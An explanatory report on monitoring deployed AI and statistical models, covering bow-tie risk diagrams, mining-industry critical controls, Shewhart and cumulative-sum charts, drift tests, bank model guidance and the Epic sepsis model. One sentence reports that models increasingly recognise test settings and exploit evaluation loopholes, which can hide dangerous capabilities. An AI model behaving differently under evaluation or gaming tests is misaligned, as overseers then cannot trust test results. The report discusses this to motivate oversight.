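# Monitoring AI systems in use and improving their controls

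## What a control is and how the monitoring loop works

A company that uses an AI system usually adds safeguards, such as a filter on what the system may write, limits on the files it may open, a person who approves payments, and a plan for going back to last month's version. Some harmful or unintended events get past all of these. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system and the parts it works with once it is in real use, so that the company can find these events and change the safeguards that let them through. Much of the method comes from older industries such as chemicals and mining, and its application to AI is new. After three workshops with practitioners in 2025, the US standards agency NIST reported in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that best practices and common terminology were still "nascent and scattered", and it sorted existing work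 into six categories.

An AI control, in the ordinary risk-management sense, is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an unwanted event involving an AI system. The research field called "AI control" is narrower and concerns how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies the vocabulary of standards such as ISO 31000 to the most capable general-purpose systems, but leaves out monitoring to keep its scope manageable.

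An unwanted event is something an AI system does or enables that its operator did not intend and that harms or could harm someone. For example, if an online shoe shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase and its chatbot tells a customer she has 60, that false promise is an unwanted event. If she posts the shoes back on day 45 and the shop refuses to pay, the shop has an incident, which is an unwanted event that has happened and that an organisation or a law treats as needing a response. If she keeps the shoes, the same promise is a near miss, an unwanted event that could have caused harm but did not.

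The chatbot failed in the same way in both cases, so the shop can learn as much from a near miss as from an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as a formal part of detection, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. People also disagree on whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harms, while the OECD's definition covers only harm that has occurred. Laws differ too.

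The *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies, sets out a test for controls. A control must be a human act, an object or a system, it must prevent or mitigate an unwanted event, and someone must be able to specify, observe, measure and audit its performance. Much of what companies list as controls would fail this test. Management plans, training and supervision all fail, although they may support controls that pass. By the same reasoning, the shoe shop's "responsible AI policy" is not a control, but a program that blocks any reply with a wrong return deadline is one, and so is a clerk's check of each refund before the money leaves.

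### The bow-tie diagram

Risk analysts often draw controls on a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event is the knot in the middle, with lines connecting it to causes on the left and consequences on the right. On each line, the analyst marks the controls that should break it. Accounts usually trace the method to Imperial Chemical Industries' notes for a 1979 lecture. The diagram combines the older fault tree, which works backwards from an event to its causes, with the older event tree, which works forwards to the possible outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an extreme AI example, with "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" as the knot. Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) is a control on the left, and a prepared incident response is one on the right.

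In the shoe shop's diagram, the knot is "the chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not give". Causes include an outdated help page among the documents the chatbot draws on, a customer who talks the chatbot into agreeing with him, and the model inventing a refund term. Preventive controls stop an event from happening, so they sit on the left. Here they are a rule that only one approved page may state the return terms, and a program that checks each reply before the customer sees it. The effects, on the right, are a customer who has lost money and a dispute over who pays. Corrective controls limit and repair those effects. The shop might have a switch that sends all refund questions to staff, and a budget for honouring promises the chatbot should not have made.

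Detective controls reveal an event and belong close to the knot. Examples are a complaints form and a program that scans finished conversations for false promises. An alert protects people only if it triggers a control on the right-hand side, so a detector is incomplete without a person to read its alerts and a switch for that person to use. Monitoring also covers the controls on both sides, because any of them can decay without immediately causing an event.

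The diagram shows separate lines with separate controls, but in software two controls may depend on the same part. If the chatbot and the program that checks its replies both take the return terms from the same outdated page, both will be wrong. BHP Billiton, a mining company whose decision tree ICMM reproduces, therefore asks whether each control is independent of the others.

AI developers can use the bow-tie method without much preparation. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Each developer drew a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The controls they named included human approval before a deletion, limits on which tools an agent may combine, time limits, and reversible actions. Many of these work by making the agent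 less capable. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is.

### Critical control management

A bow-tie for a serious risk can list more controls than anyone can watch carefully. Mining companies deal with this through critical control management. A company first identifies each "material unwanted event", one whose potential consequences pass a threshold it has set. ICMM recommends basing the threshold on consequences alone, since people may well misjudge how likely a rare disaster is. The company then picks the few controls whose loss would significantly raise the risk even with all the others in place. Each of these critical controls gets an owner, a performance standard and a scheduled check, which ICMM calls verification.

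ICMM gives the example of miners who breathe too much diesel exhaust. The critical control is the closed cab of the mining vehicle. Its performance standard requires air pressure inside the cab high enough to keep particles out, a filter that is more than 99 per cent efficient, and an alarm for falling pressure. A maintenance supervisor reviews the inspection records and reports each week to the maintenance superintendent, who owns the control. The superintendent reports to the mine manager, who owns the risk as a whole. The mine also decides in advance that if 5 per cent of inspections find ventilation faults that nobody fixes before the truck goes back to work, managers must stop work, review the control or investigate.

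These checks continue even when nothing appears to be wrong. ICMM says an absence of accidents "must not be taken as evidence" of working controls, because when several controls guard against the same event, one can fail while another still prevents the event.

According to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls* (2026), ICMM assessed 26 fatal incidents at its member mining companies in 2025. In 19, the main failure was poor execution of a control that the company already had. In 5 it was bad design, and in the other 2 the control was absent or nobody had identified it. ICMM also found no consistent correlation between injury rates and deaths across companies, and recordable injuries reached a record low in a year when 39 workers died. For an AI operator, a falling count of small chatbot errors may likewise not mean that serious failures are becoming less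 likely.

The same figures count somewhat against critical control management, or at least against the idea that adopting it is enough. Deaths among ICMM's members have generally risen since 2021, years after the guide came out. ICMM responded by making the method more demanding. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that the guide's April 2026 edition adds readiness checks and stricter criteria for verifying controls.

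Ownership and verification are also where the IBM developers were weakest. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, and the team that had built the tool did not consider fixing it a priority. Lee and colleagues also found that developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. A mine with the same gaps in its cab controls would not meet ICMM's standard. The interviews covered a single company, so they cannot show how common these problems are.

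### The loop, from signal to tested change

Monitoring improves controls through a loop of six steps: a signal, triage, containment, analysis of causes, a changed control, and a test that the change worked. The shoe shop can illustrate all six. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 on a Monday morning. It posts the new terms on its website but leaves the old help page among the documents its chatbot searches. At ten o'clock, the chatbot wrongly promises a customer 60 days for the first time.

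The signal may come from a machine or a person. The shop runs finished conversations through a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, here "false promise" and "harmless". A customer might also complain, or a clerk might notice a run of angry emails. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. This step fails when the monitor doesn't examine the relevant conversations, or misses the fault in them, and no customer reports it.

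Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations before the shop discovers the problem, and 50 of them contain a false promise. The classifier handles only English, so it examines 8,000 of the conversations, 40 of which contain a false promise. It flags 30 of those 40, along with 120 harmless conversations.

| Measure | Meaning in the shop | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all conversations that the monitor examines | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
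| Recall | Share of false promises that the monitor flags, among the conversations it examines | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags | 120 / 7,960 | 1.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that contain a false promise | 30 / 150 | 20% |
| Time to detection | From the first false promise until the shop learns of the problem | Monday 10:00 to Wednesday 16:00 | 54 hours |

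Recall of 75 per cent sounds respectable, but with the gap in coverage the monitor catches only 30 of the 50 false promises, or 60 per cent. The false-positive rate looks tiny, and yet four alerts in five are false, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. If *p* is the share of examined conversations that contain a false promise, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

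Here *p* is 0.5 per cent. If false promises were ten times rarer, the same classifier would have a precision of about 2.4 per cent, and staff would open about forty alerts to find one real case.

Recall is also the hardest of these numbers to measure. The table gives recall as if someone had counted every miss, but a real shop has to estimate the misses by reading conversations the classifier did not flag. Only 10 of the 7,850 unflagged conversations contain a false promise, so an employee who reads a random 200 will find none about three times in four, and may conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

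Triage means sorting alerts by credibility and severity to decide who must act and how fast. The classifier flagged the first false promise within a minute, but the alert then waited in a queue of mostly false ones until Wednesday afternoon, and those hours count towards the time to detection. Sidhu and colleagues say that as systems grow, it gets harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts. Triage can also fail when staff treat each alert as a separate, minor problem. Thirty clerks might each settle one customer's refund without anyone noticing that all thirty cases have the same cause.

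Containment starts before anyone understands the fault. At half past four on Wednesday, the shop sends every refund question to its staff. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version after a faulty change, would not have helped, because last week's chatbot searches the same old page. A filter on the word "refund" would miss "you'll get your money back". Switching off the whole chatbot would work, but it would leave customers with other questions waiting in a long telephone queue. The shop must also find the customers who have already been promised something, including the 20 the monitor missed, and it must save the records before anyone restarts or repairs anything.

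How far the analysis of causes can go depends on those records, but it should go further than "the model made a mistake". ICMM suggests asking "why" repeatedly, and adds harder questions for a control that has failed: was it designed for this situation, did its owner understand it, and could the scheduled checks have revealed the weakness in time? The shop had a program that checked every reply before sending it, but the program let the promises through because it compared them with the old help page. The legal department had changed the terms and the web team had published them, but no one owned the chatbot's documents, so the old page was still there. An analysis can also stall because the fault can't be made to happen again. One of the IBM developers said that if the team "can't reproduce the output, it's really hard to fix".

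The changed control should be a corrective action, which removes the cause of the problem, whereas paying the 50 customers only repairs the effects. The shop's options vary in strength. It could add a sentence to the chatbot's instructions telling it to respect the 30-day limit, but an instruction does not guarantee that the model will comply. Another IBM developer complained that "the constraints are not really constraints". ICMM reproduces one member's scale, on which controls that depend on people's skill and judgement never reach the grade needed for the worst events, while engineered controls that run automatically can. This suggests taking the decision away from the chatbot, so that the order system works out whether a purchase still qualifies and the chatbot only displays the result. The shop also names an owner for the return terms. This step fails when the change covers only the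 reported wording or creates a new fault, such as a chatbot that refuses refunds to customers entitled to them.

The last step is to test whether the change worked. The shop replays the saved conversations with many rewordings, adds valid refund requests to catch wrongful refusals, and runs each case several times because the chatbot's answers vary. After 30 replays without an error, the true failure rate on such questions could still be nearly 10 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.5 per cent takes about 600 replays without an error, and both limits hold only if the test questions resemble real ones.

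A single successful test does not show that a control will still work next month. The shop therefore makes the new refund check a critical control, owned by the head of customer service. Each week a program sends the chatbot 600 test questions, and if the chatbot gives even one wrong deadline, refund questions go back to staff. This testing, called control verification, means the loop can detect problems without waiting for a customer to be harmed.

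### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

Testing can find a fault before it harms anyone, so monitoring shouldn't replace it. But a test covers only a small sample of what people will do. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. A trial of 500 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, while a chatbot as busy as the shoe shop's will run into it every two or three days. This calculation overstates how well the test works, because it assumes that the trial conversations resemble real ones. Sidhu and colleagues point to attacks and unplanned uses, which a tester cannot sample in advance.

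Variation between runs adds to the problem, especially for agents. An ordinary program that passes a test will pass it again, but an agent may choose a different tool or plan in a nearly identical situation. Eight of the 35 IBM developers raised this as a risk. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and found the result more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability". The team later went back to a predefined workflow.

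Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This makes good behaviour in the laboratory weaker evidence of behaviour outside it, however many test cases the developer runs.

Conditions also change. The shoe shop's chatbot could have passed a thorough test on the Friday before the new terms, because 60 days was still the right answer. By Monday that answer was wrong, although nobody had changed the model. The same problem occurs in mines, where ground shifts and gas levels change. CIM Magazine, citing ICMM's analysis, reports that working conditions can come to differ from those engineers assumed in the original risk assessment.

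## Control charts and drift tests for prediction models, 1920s to early 2020s

Factories had to deal with changing conditions long before AI systems existed. A lathe may cut more bad parts as its blade wears down, but the number of rejects also varies by chance, so an inspector who counts a few more than yesterday has to decide whether anything has changed. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew up a chart for making this decision. He wanted engineers to look for a cause only when the count exceeded what chance would normally produce, because readjusting a stable process after each small rise usually adds variation.

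Walter Shewhart described specification, production and inspection as a circle, with inspection results feeding into the next specification. The statistician W. Edwards Deming taught a version of the idea in Japan in 1950, and Japanese managers reworked it into the plan-do-check-act cycle. A team plans a change and predicts its effect, tries it, compares the result with the prediction, then adopts or drops the change. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard for AI, follows the same cycle. The checking step needs a control chart or something like it, because a manager who compares a bad week with a good one can easily mistake luck for improvement.

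### A control chart for an error rate

Suppose a company checks 1,000 of its model's decisions a day and normally finds 2 per cent of them wrong. If each decision has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the error rate among *n* checked decisions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Shewhart put his limits three standard deviations either side of the normal rate:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

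Here the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points, which gives limits of about 0.7 and 3.3 per cent. The company investigates any day with 34 or more errors. If nothing has changed, this happens on about one day in 400. A day with six or fewer errors is also worth investigating, because the person checking may have stopped paying attention.

If the true error rate rises to 3 per cent and stays there, the company will find 30 errors on an average day, which is still under the limit. Only about one day in four will have 34 or more, so the average wait for an alarm is four days, and there is about a 6 per cent chance that ten days will pass without one. A 50 per cent increase in errors is serious for most uses, but on any single day it is hard to tell from chance variation.

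The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, and with AI systems they often don't. One outdated help page can produce thirty wrong answers in an afternoon. The error rate then varies more from day to day than the formula allows, and the company gets more false alarms than it expected. It can instead set the limits from the variation it has seen over a stable period. With very large samples, the alarm will also go off for changes too small to matter. At a million checked decisions a day, for example, the upper limit falls to 2.04 per cent.

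Shewhart's chart is slow to reveal small, lasting shifts because each day's result stands alone. Four days in a row with 28 errors would be unusual at a true rate of 2 per cent, but none of the four crosses the limit. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds up the evidence, the cumulative-sum chart. Each day the company updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + today's errors − *k*).

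The allowance *k* is about halfway between the normal number of errors and the number the company wants to detect. To detect a rise from 20 errors a day to 25, the company would set *k* at 22.5. While errors average 20 a day, the total tends to fall by 2.5 a day, but the formula stops it from going below zero so that a long run of good days can't hide a later decline. After the rise, the total tends to grow by 2.5 a day. If the total starts at zero and the company then finds 27, 24, 29, 26 and 28 errors on successive days, the total rises to 4.5, 6, 12.5, 16 and 21.5.

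With an alarm threshold of 18, the cumulative sum gives about as few false alarms as Shewhart's chart. It would alert the company on the fifth of those days, while all five would look normal on Shewhart's chart. On average, the cumulative sum takes about eight days to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and Shewhart's chart takes about three weeks. For a rise to 3 per cent, the averages are about three days and four days. Shewhart's chart is better at detecting a sudden one-day jump. A day with 35 errors crosses its limit at once but adds only 12.5 to the running total, so a careful operator keeps both charts.

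### Banks and the comparison with outcomes

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a trading portfolio could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on such models, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) told banks to monitor each model from its first real use and review it at least once a year. It also said that the people validating a model should generally have no stake in the result and should have explicit authority to challenge the developers.

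The core of the guidance is outcomes analysis, which means comparing what a model predicted with what then happened. In back-testing, a bank makes this comparison using data from a period it did not use to build the model. Suppose a trading model forecasts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the bank expects two or three such days. If it has eight, the model is probably wrong, because a correct model would produce at least eight in fewer than one year out of 200. The OCC also wanted banks to check whether the bad days came in clusters, since a model can produce the right number of bad days and still fail whenever markets are in trouble.

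The regulators also expected banks to study overrides, the cases in which an employee ignores or reverses the model's output. If overrides are common, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Banks can track overrides immediately, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. For models that forecast far ahead, the regulators recommended supplementing back-testing with early-warning measures that start soon after launch.

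SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short of it, and in practice it made monitoring a duty. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis but lets the timing of validation vary from model to model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will no longer face supervisory criticism solely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

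The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said in an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of both. On 4 November, it issued a framework for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a recent presidential order's term for AI. Examiners may look at whether a bank monitors rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no requirements for banks. As a result, the most detailed US guidance on monitoring bank models covers a credit score but not the chatbot that explains the score to a customer, and it no longer binds banks.

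### Drift when the right answers come late

Operators can plot errors on a control chart only if they know which decisions were wrong. A bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call the correct answers "labels". When labels are late or missing, operators often watch for drift instead. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make the system less accurate.

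Some kinds of drift are easier to detect without labels than others. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes does not, as when more young people apply for loans but a young person on a given income is as likely to repay as before. Under label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common but the cases that have it look the same. In a recession, for example, more borrowers default, but they resemble earlier defaulters. Under concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so a borrower who would have repaid last year no longer can because rents have gone up. A bank can detect covariate shift from its application forms alone. It can often detect label shift that way too, because a larger share of future defaulters changes the overall mix of applicants, but concept drift may not change the forms at all.

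Lenders commonly measure changes in inputs with the population stability index. They divide a variable such as income into bands and compare the share of cases in each band now, *a*, with the share when they built the model, *e*:

index = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*).

Suppose the bank divides its applicants into high, middle and low income, and the shares move from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 30 and 30. The high band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022. The middle band contributes nothing, and the low band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The index is the sum of these, about 0.06. By convention, analysts read anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major change.

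Accuracy may still have fallen. Suppose the model misjudges 2 per cent of high-income applicants, 4 per cent of middle-income applicants and 15 per cent of low-income applicants. The table compares the original mix of applicants with three possible changes.

| What happens | Applicants by band | Errors by band | Index | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 50 / 30 / 20% | 2 / 4 / 15% | 0 | 5.2% |
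| More low-income applicants | 40 / 30 / 30% | 2 / 4 / 15% | 0.06 | 6.5% |
| Same applicants, but repayment changes | 50 / 30 / 20% | 2 / 4 / 30% | 0 | 8.2% |
| Far more high-income applicants | 80 / 15 / 5% | 2 / 4 / 15% | 0.45 | 3.0% |

The error rate rises by a quarter in the case where the index gives a "stable" reading of 0.06. The worst deterioration in the table has an index of zero, and the only change that would set off an alarm makes the model more accurate overall. The index measures how far the inputs have moved, but the harm depends on where they moved and how well the model does there. The bank can still use the index to detect faults, such as a broken data feed that has started to record every income as zero.

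The fixed cut-offs also don't account for the number of cases. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. A two-sample test accounts for sample size by calculating how often two samples from the same source would differ at least this much. One common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example, the bank's share of applicants in the top band fell from 50 to 40 per cent, and its share in the top two bands fell from 80 to 70 per cent, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, any gap above about 6 points is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the test detects a change that the index's cut-offs class as stable.

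Images and text are harder to monitor because they have thousands of variables, and testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to avoid this problem on several datasets that they had deliberately altered. The best method passed both samples through an already trained classifier, which reduces each image to a few numbers, and ran the two-sample test on those numbers. They also trained a separate model to tell old data from new. If that model succeeds, the data have changed, and a person can inspect the examples it most easily identifies as new. Rabanser and colleagues found these examples useful for judging whether a shift was harmful, which the test result alone does not show.

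### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary statistical tests do not allow for a monitoring team checking its numbers every day. A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once. If the team tests a fresh batch of data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent. The team could use a much stricter level, but it would need to know in advance how many tests it was going to run.

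*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) addresses this problem and the benign shifts that ordinary drift tests also flag. Its method tracks the model's error rate, or another measure of loss, rather than the inputs. The user sets a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and the method raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that the error rate has risen above its original level by more than that.

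Their tool is the confidence sequence, a range that has, say, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at every moment from the first case onwards. A simple way to build one is to divide up the permitted risk of error, *α*. The team spends *α* / (*t*(*t* + 1)) of it on the look after case number *t*. These amounts add up to *α* however long the monitoring lasts. A standard inequality then gives a lower limit for the true error rate:

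lower limit = observed error rate − √(ln(*t*(*t* + 1) / *α*) / (2*t*)).

The team raises the alarm when this limit exceeds the original error rate plus the tolerance. Because the original rate is also an estimate, the team uses an upper limit for it. If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most *α*, even if someone checks after every case.

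The guarantee slows detection. This simple limit needs about 133,000 labelled cases to establish a rise in the error rate from a known 2 per cent to 3 per cent, with no tolerance and an *α* of 5 per cent. At 1,000 checked cases a day, that takes more than four months. Shewhart's chart takes four days, but a team that uses it for several years will certainly have false alarms. Confidence sequences that exploit the low variance of rare errors need far fewer cases than the simple limit, but are still slower than a chart without the guarantee.

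An average that starts at launch also responds slowly to late failures. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which builds on this work, tests the average loss over all the time steps so far. If a model's error rate is 2 per cent for 100 days and then jumps to 4 per cent, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3 per cent. Methods designed to locate a change avoid some of this delay. With the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay falls as the increase in loss grows, so it detects the most harmful shifts soonest. To address the shortage of labels, the 2026 method uses a second model to guess the missing ones and a small set of true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. All these methods still need some true labels, and in medicine the hospital's response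 can alter those labels.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic patient records to US hospitals, sold a model that gave every patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test by people outside the company on patients whose data the developers had not used.

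The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers then determined which patients had developed sepsis, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. They excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then.

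The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33 per cent. It flagged 6,971 stays, but only about 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics, 7 per cent of all those with sepsis.

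The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict what doctors had already noticed, and the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said. A hospital that monitored the model against Epic's definition could have seen good results for years.

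Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently, and had not mentioned two other studies of the product, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* includes a statement from the company that a higher alert threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also does not affect the area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The complaint about definitions is stronger, and Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

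One hospital's result might also have been unusually poor. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance varied between hospitals in a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a figure of 0.65, close to the Michigan result. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. Epic's model for predicting readmissions did much better, with a combined figure of 0.70 against the company's 0.73, so performance does not always drop sharply outside the developer's own tests.

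Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study came out, so the criticism cannot have started the redesign, though it may have influenced it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients' data. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ damage.

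*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. With the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis, roughly double the old model's share. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

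The four sites needed different alert levels to reach 60 per cent recall, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases than intended. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases had already begun by then and were excluded from the evaluation, so the recall figure overstates how many of the hospital's sepsis patients the model could help.

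### When a useful alert changes the outcome

The new model's performance figures are harder to interpret because they come from hospitals where doctors were already acting on its alerts. Suppose 100 patients have the same pattern of blood pressure and temperature, and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The model flags all 100, and doctors treat them early, preventing 20 of the cases. The hospital's records now show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the precision of the alerts appears to have fallen from 40 per cent to 20 because the treatment they prompted prevented half the cases.

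Retraining can then harm patients. A model retrained on the new records will estimate the risk for such patients at 20 per cent. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30 per cent, these patients no longer get one, and the 20 preventable cases occur again. At the next retraining the records show a risk of 40 per cent again, and the alerts return. A drift monitor would correctly register each swing as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but retraining, the usual remedy for concept drift, causes the swings.

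Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, so some patients whose organs were failing for another reason would be recorded as correctly predicted sepsis. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would not count as a case. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that all four sites had already used alerts from the old one. This is only partly reassuring, because prevented cases and added ones could cancel out in the overall rate.

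Wong and colleagues say that this problem has "no standard solution". The cleanest approach is to run a model silently, so that nobody sees its scores and they cannot affect outcomes. The hospitals did this with the old model once the new one had taken over its alerts, but they could not silence both at once because staff relied on having one. The comparison may therefore favour the new model somewhat, since only its alerts could affect the labels. A hospital can also withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, but when an hour's delay matters, this is hard to justify unless there is real doubt that the alerts help. Otherwise, it can record who received an alert and what treatment followed, and avoid counting every treated patient who stayed well as a false alarm.

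If a bank rejects every applicant its model rates as risky, it never learns which of them would have repaid, and a retrained model repeats the old one's mistakes about them. Some lenders therefore approve a small random sample of applicants they would normally reject. They lose money on some of these loans, but they get repayment data that the model's decisions have not filtered.

### Approving updates in advance

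Regulation can discourage medical device manufacturers from updating their models to correct for drift. In the United States, a company usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model can easily be such a change. A manufacturer that had to submit every retrained version might leave an ageing model in place.

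In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to update medical devices without another application if the FDA has already accepted a predetermined change control plan covering the updates. The manufacturer submits this plan when it first applies for approval. In it, the manufacturer describes the intended updates, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the result, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Changes outside the plan still need the usual review. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

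A sepsis tool's plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose. The plan might require the new version to match the old one's recall on patients held out for testing, with no drop for any age group, and require the manufacturer to restore the old version if a test after release fails. Adding an input or extending the tool to children would need a new application. Comparing the two versions resembles the parallel test that the OCC recommended to banks in 2011, in which the old and adjusted models are both checked against the same real outcomes and the adjusted model must perform better before it replaces the old one.

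If early treatment has removed the successes from the test data, a retrained model that has learned to ignore treatable patients can pass the tests in a plan of this kind. The manufacturer would need to specify in the plan, from the start, how to handle such data. The plans also apply only to products that go through FDA review, and US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions.

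Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that much medical AI gets less attention after installation than these methods would allow. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis of US hospitals, report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Epic's second sepsis model had reached 731 hospitals by August 2025, but Wong and colleagues published the first independent study of it across several health systems in February 2026, more than three years after the model's release. Four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

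## Classifiers, human review and quick fixes for chatbots, from 2022

An operator has no record of correct answers to check a chatbot's replies against, whereas a hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had sepsis, and a bank learns whether a borrower repaid. If someone asks for a poem, or for advice about a quarrel with her sister, thousands of different replies would be acceptable, so the operator cannot calculate an error rate to plot on Shewhart's chart. It can only decide which kinds of output it considers harmful, and even those judgements depend on context. "I will kill you" may be a threat in a message to a neighbour but an ordinary line in a crime story.

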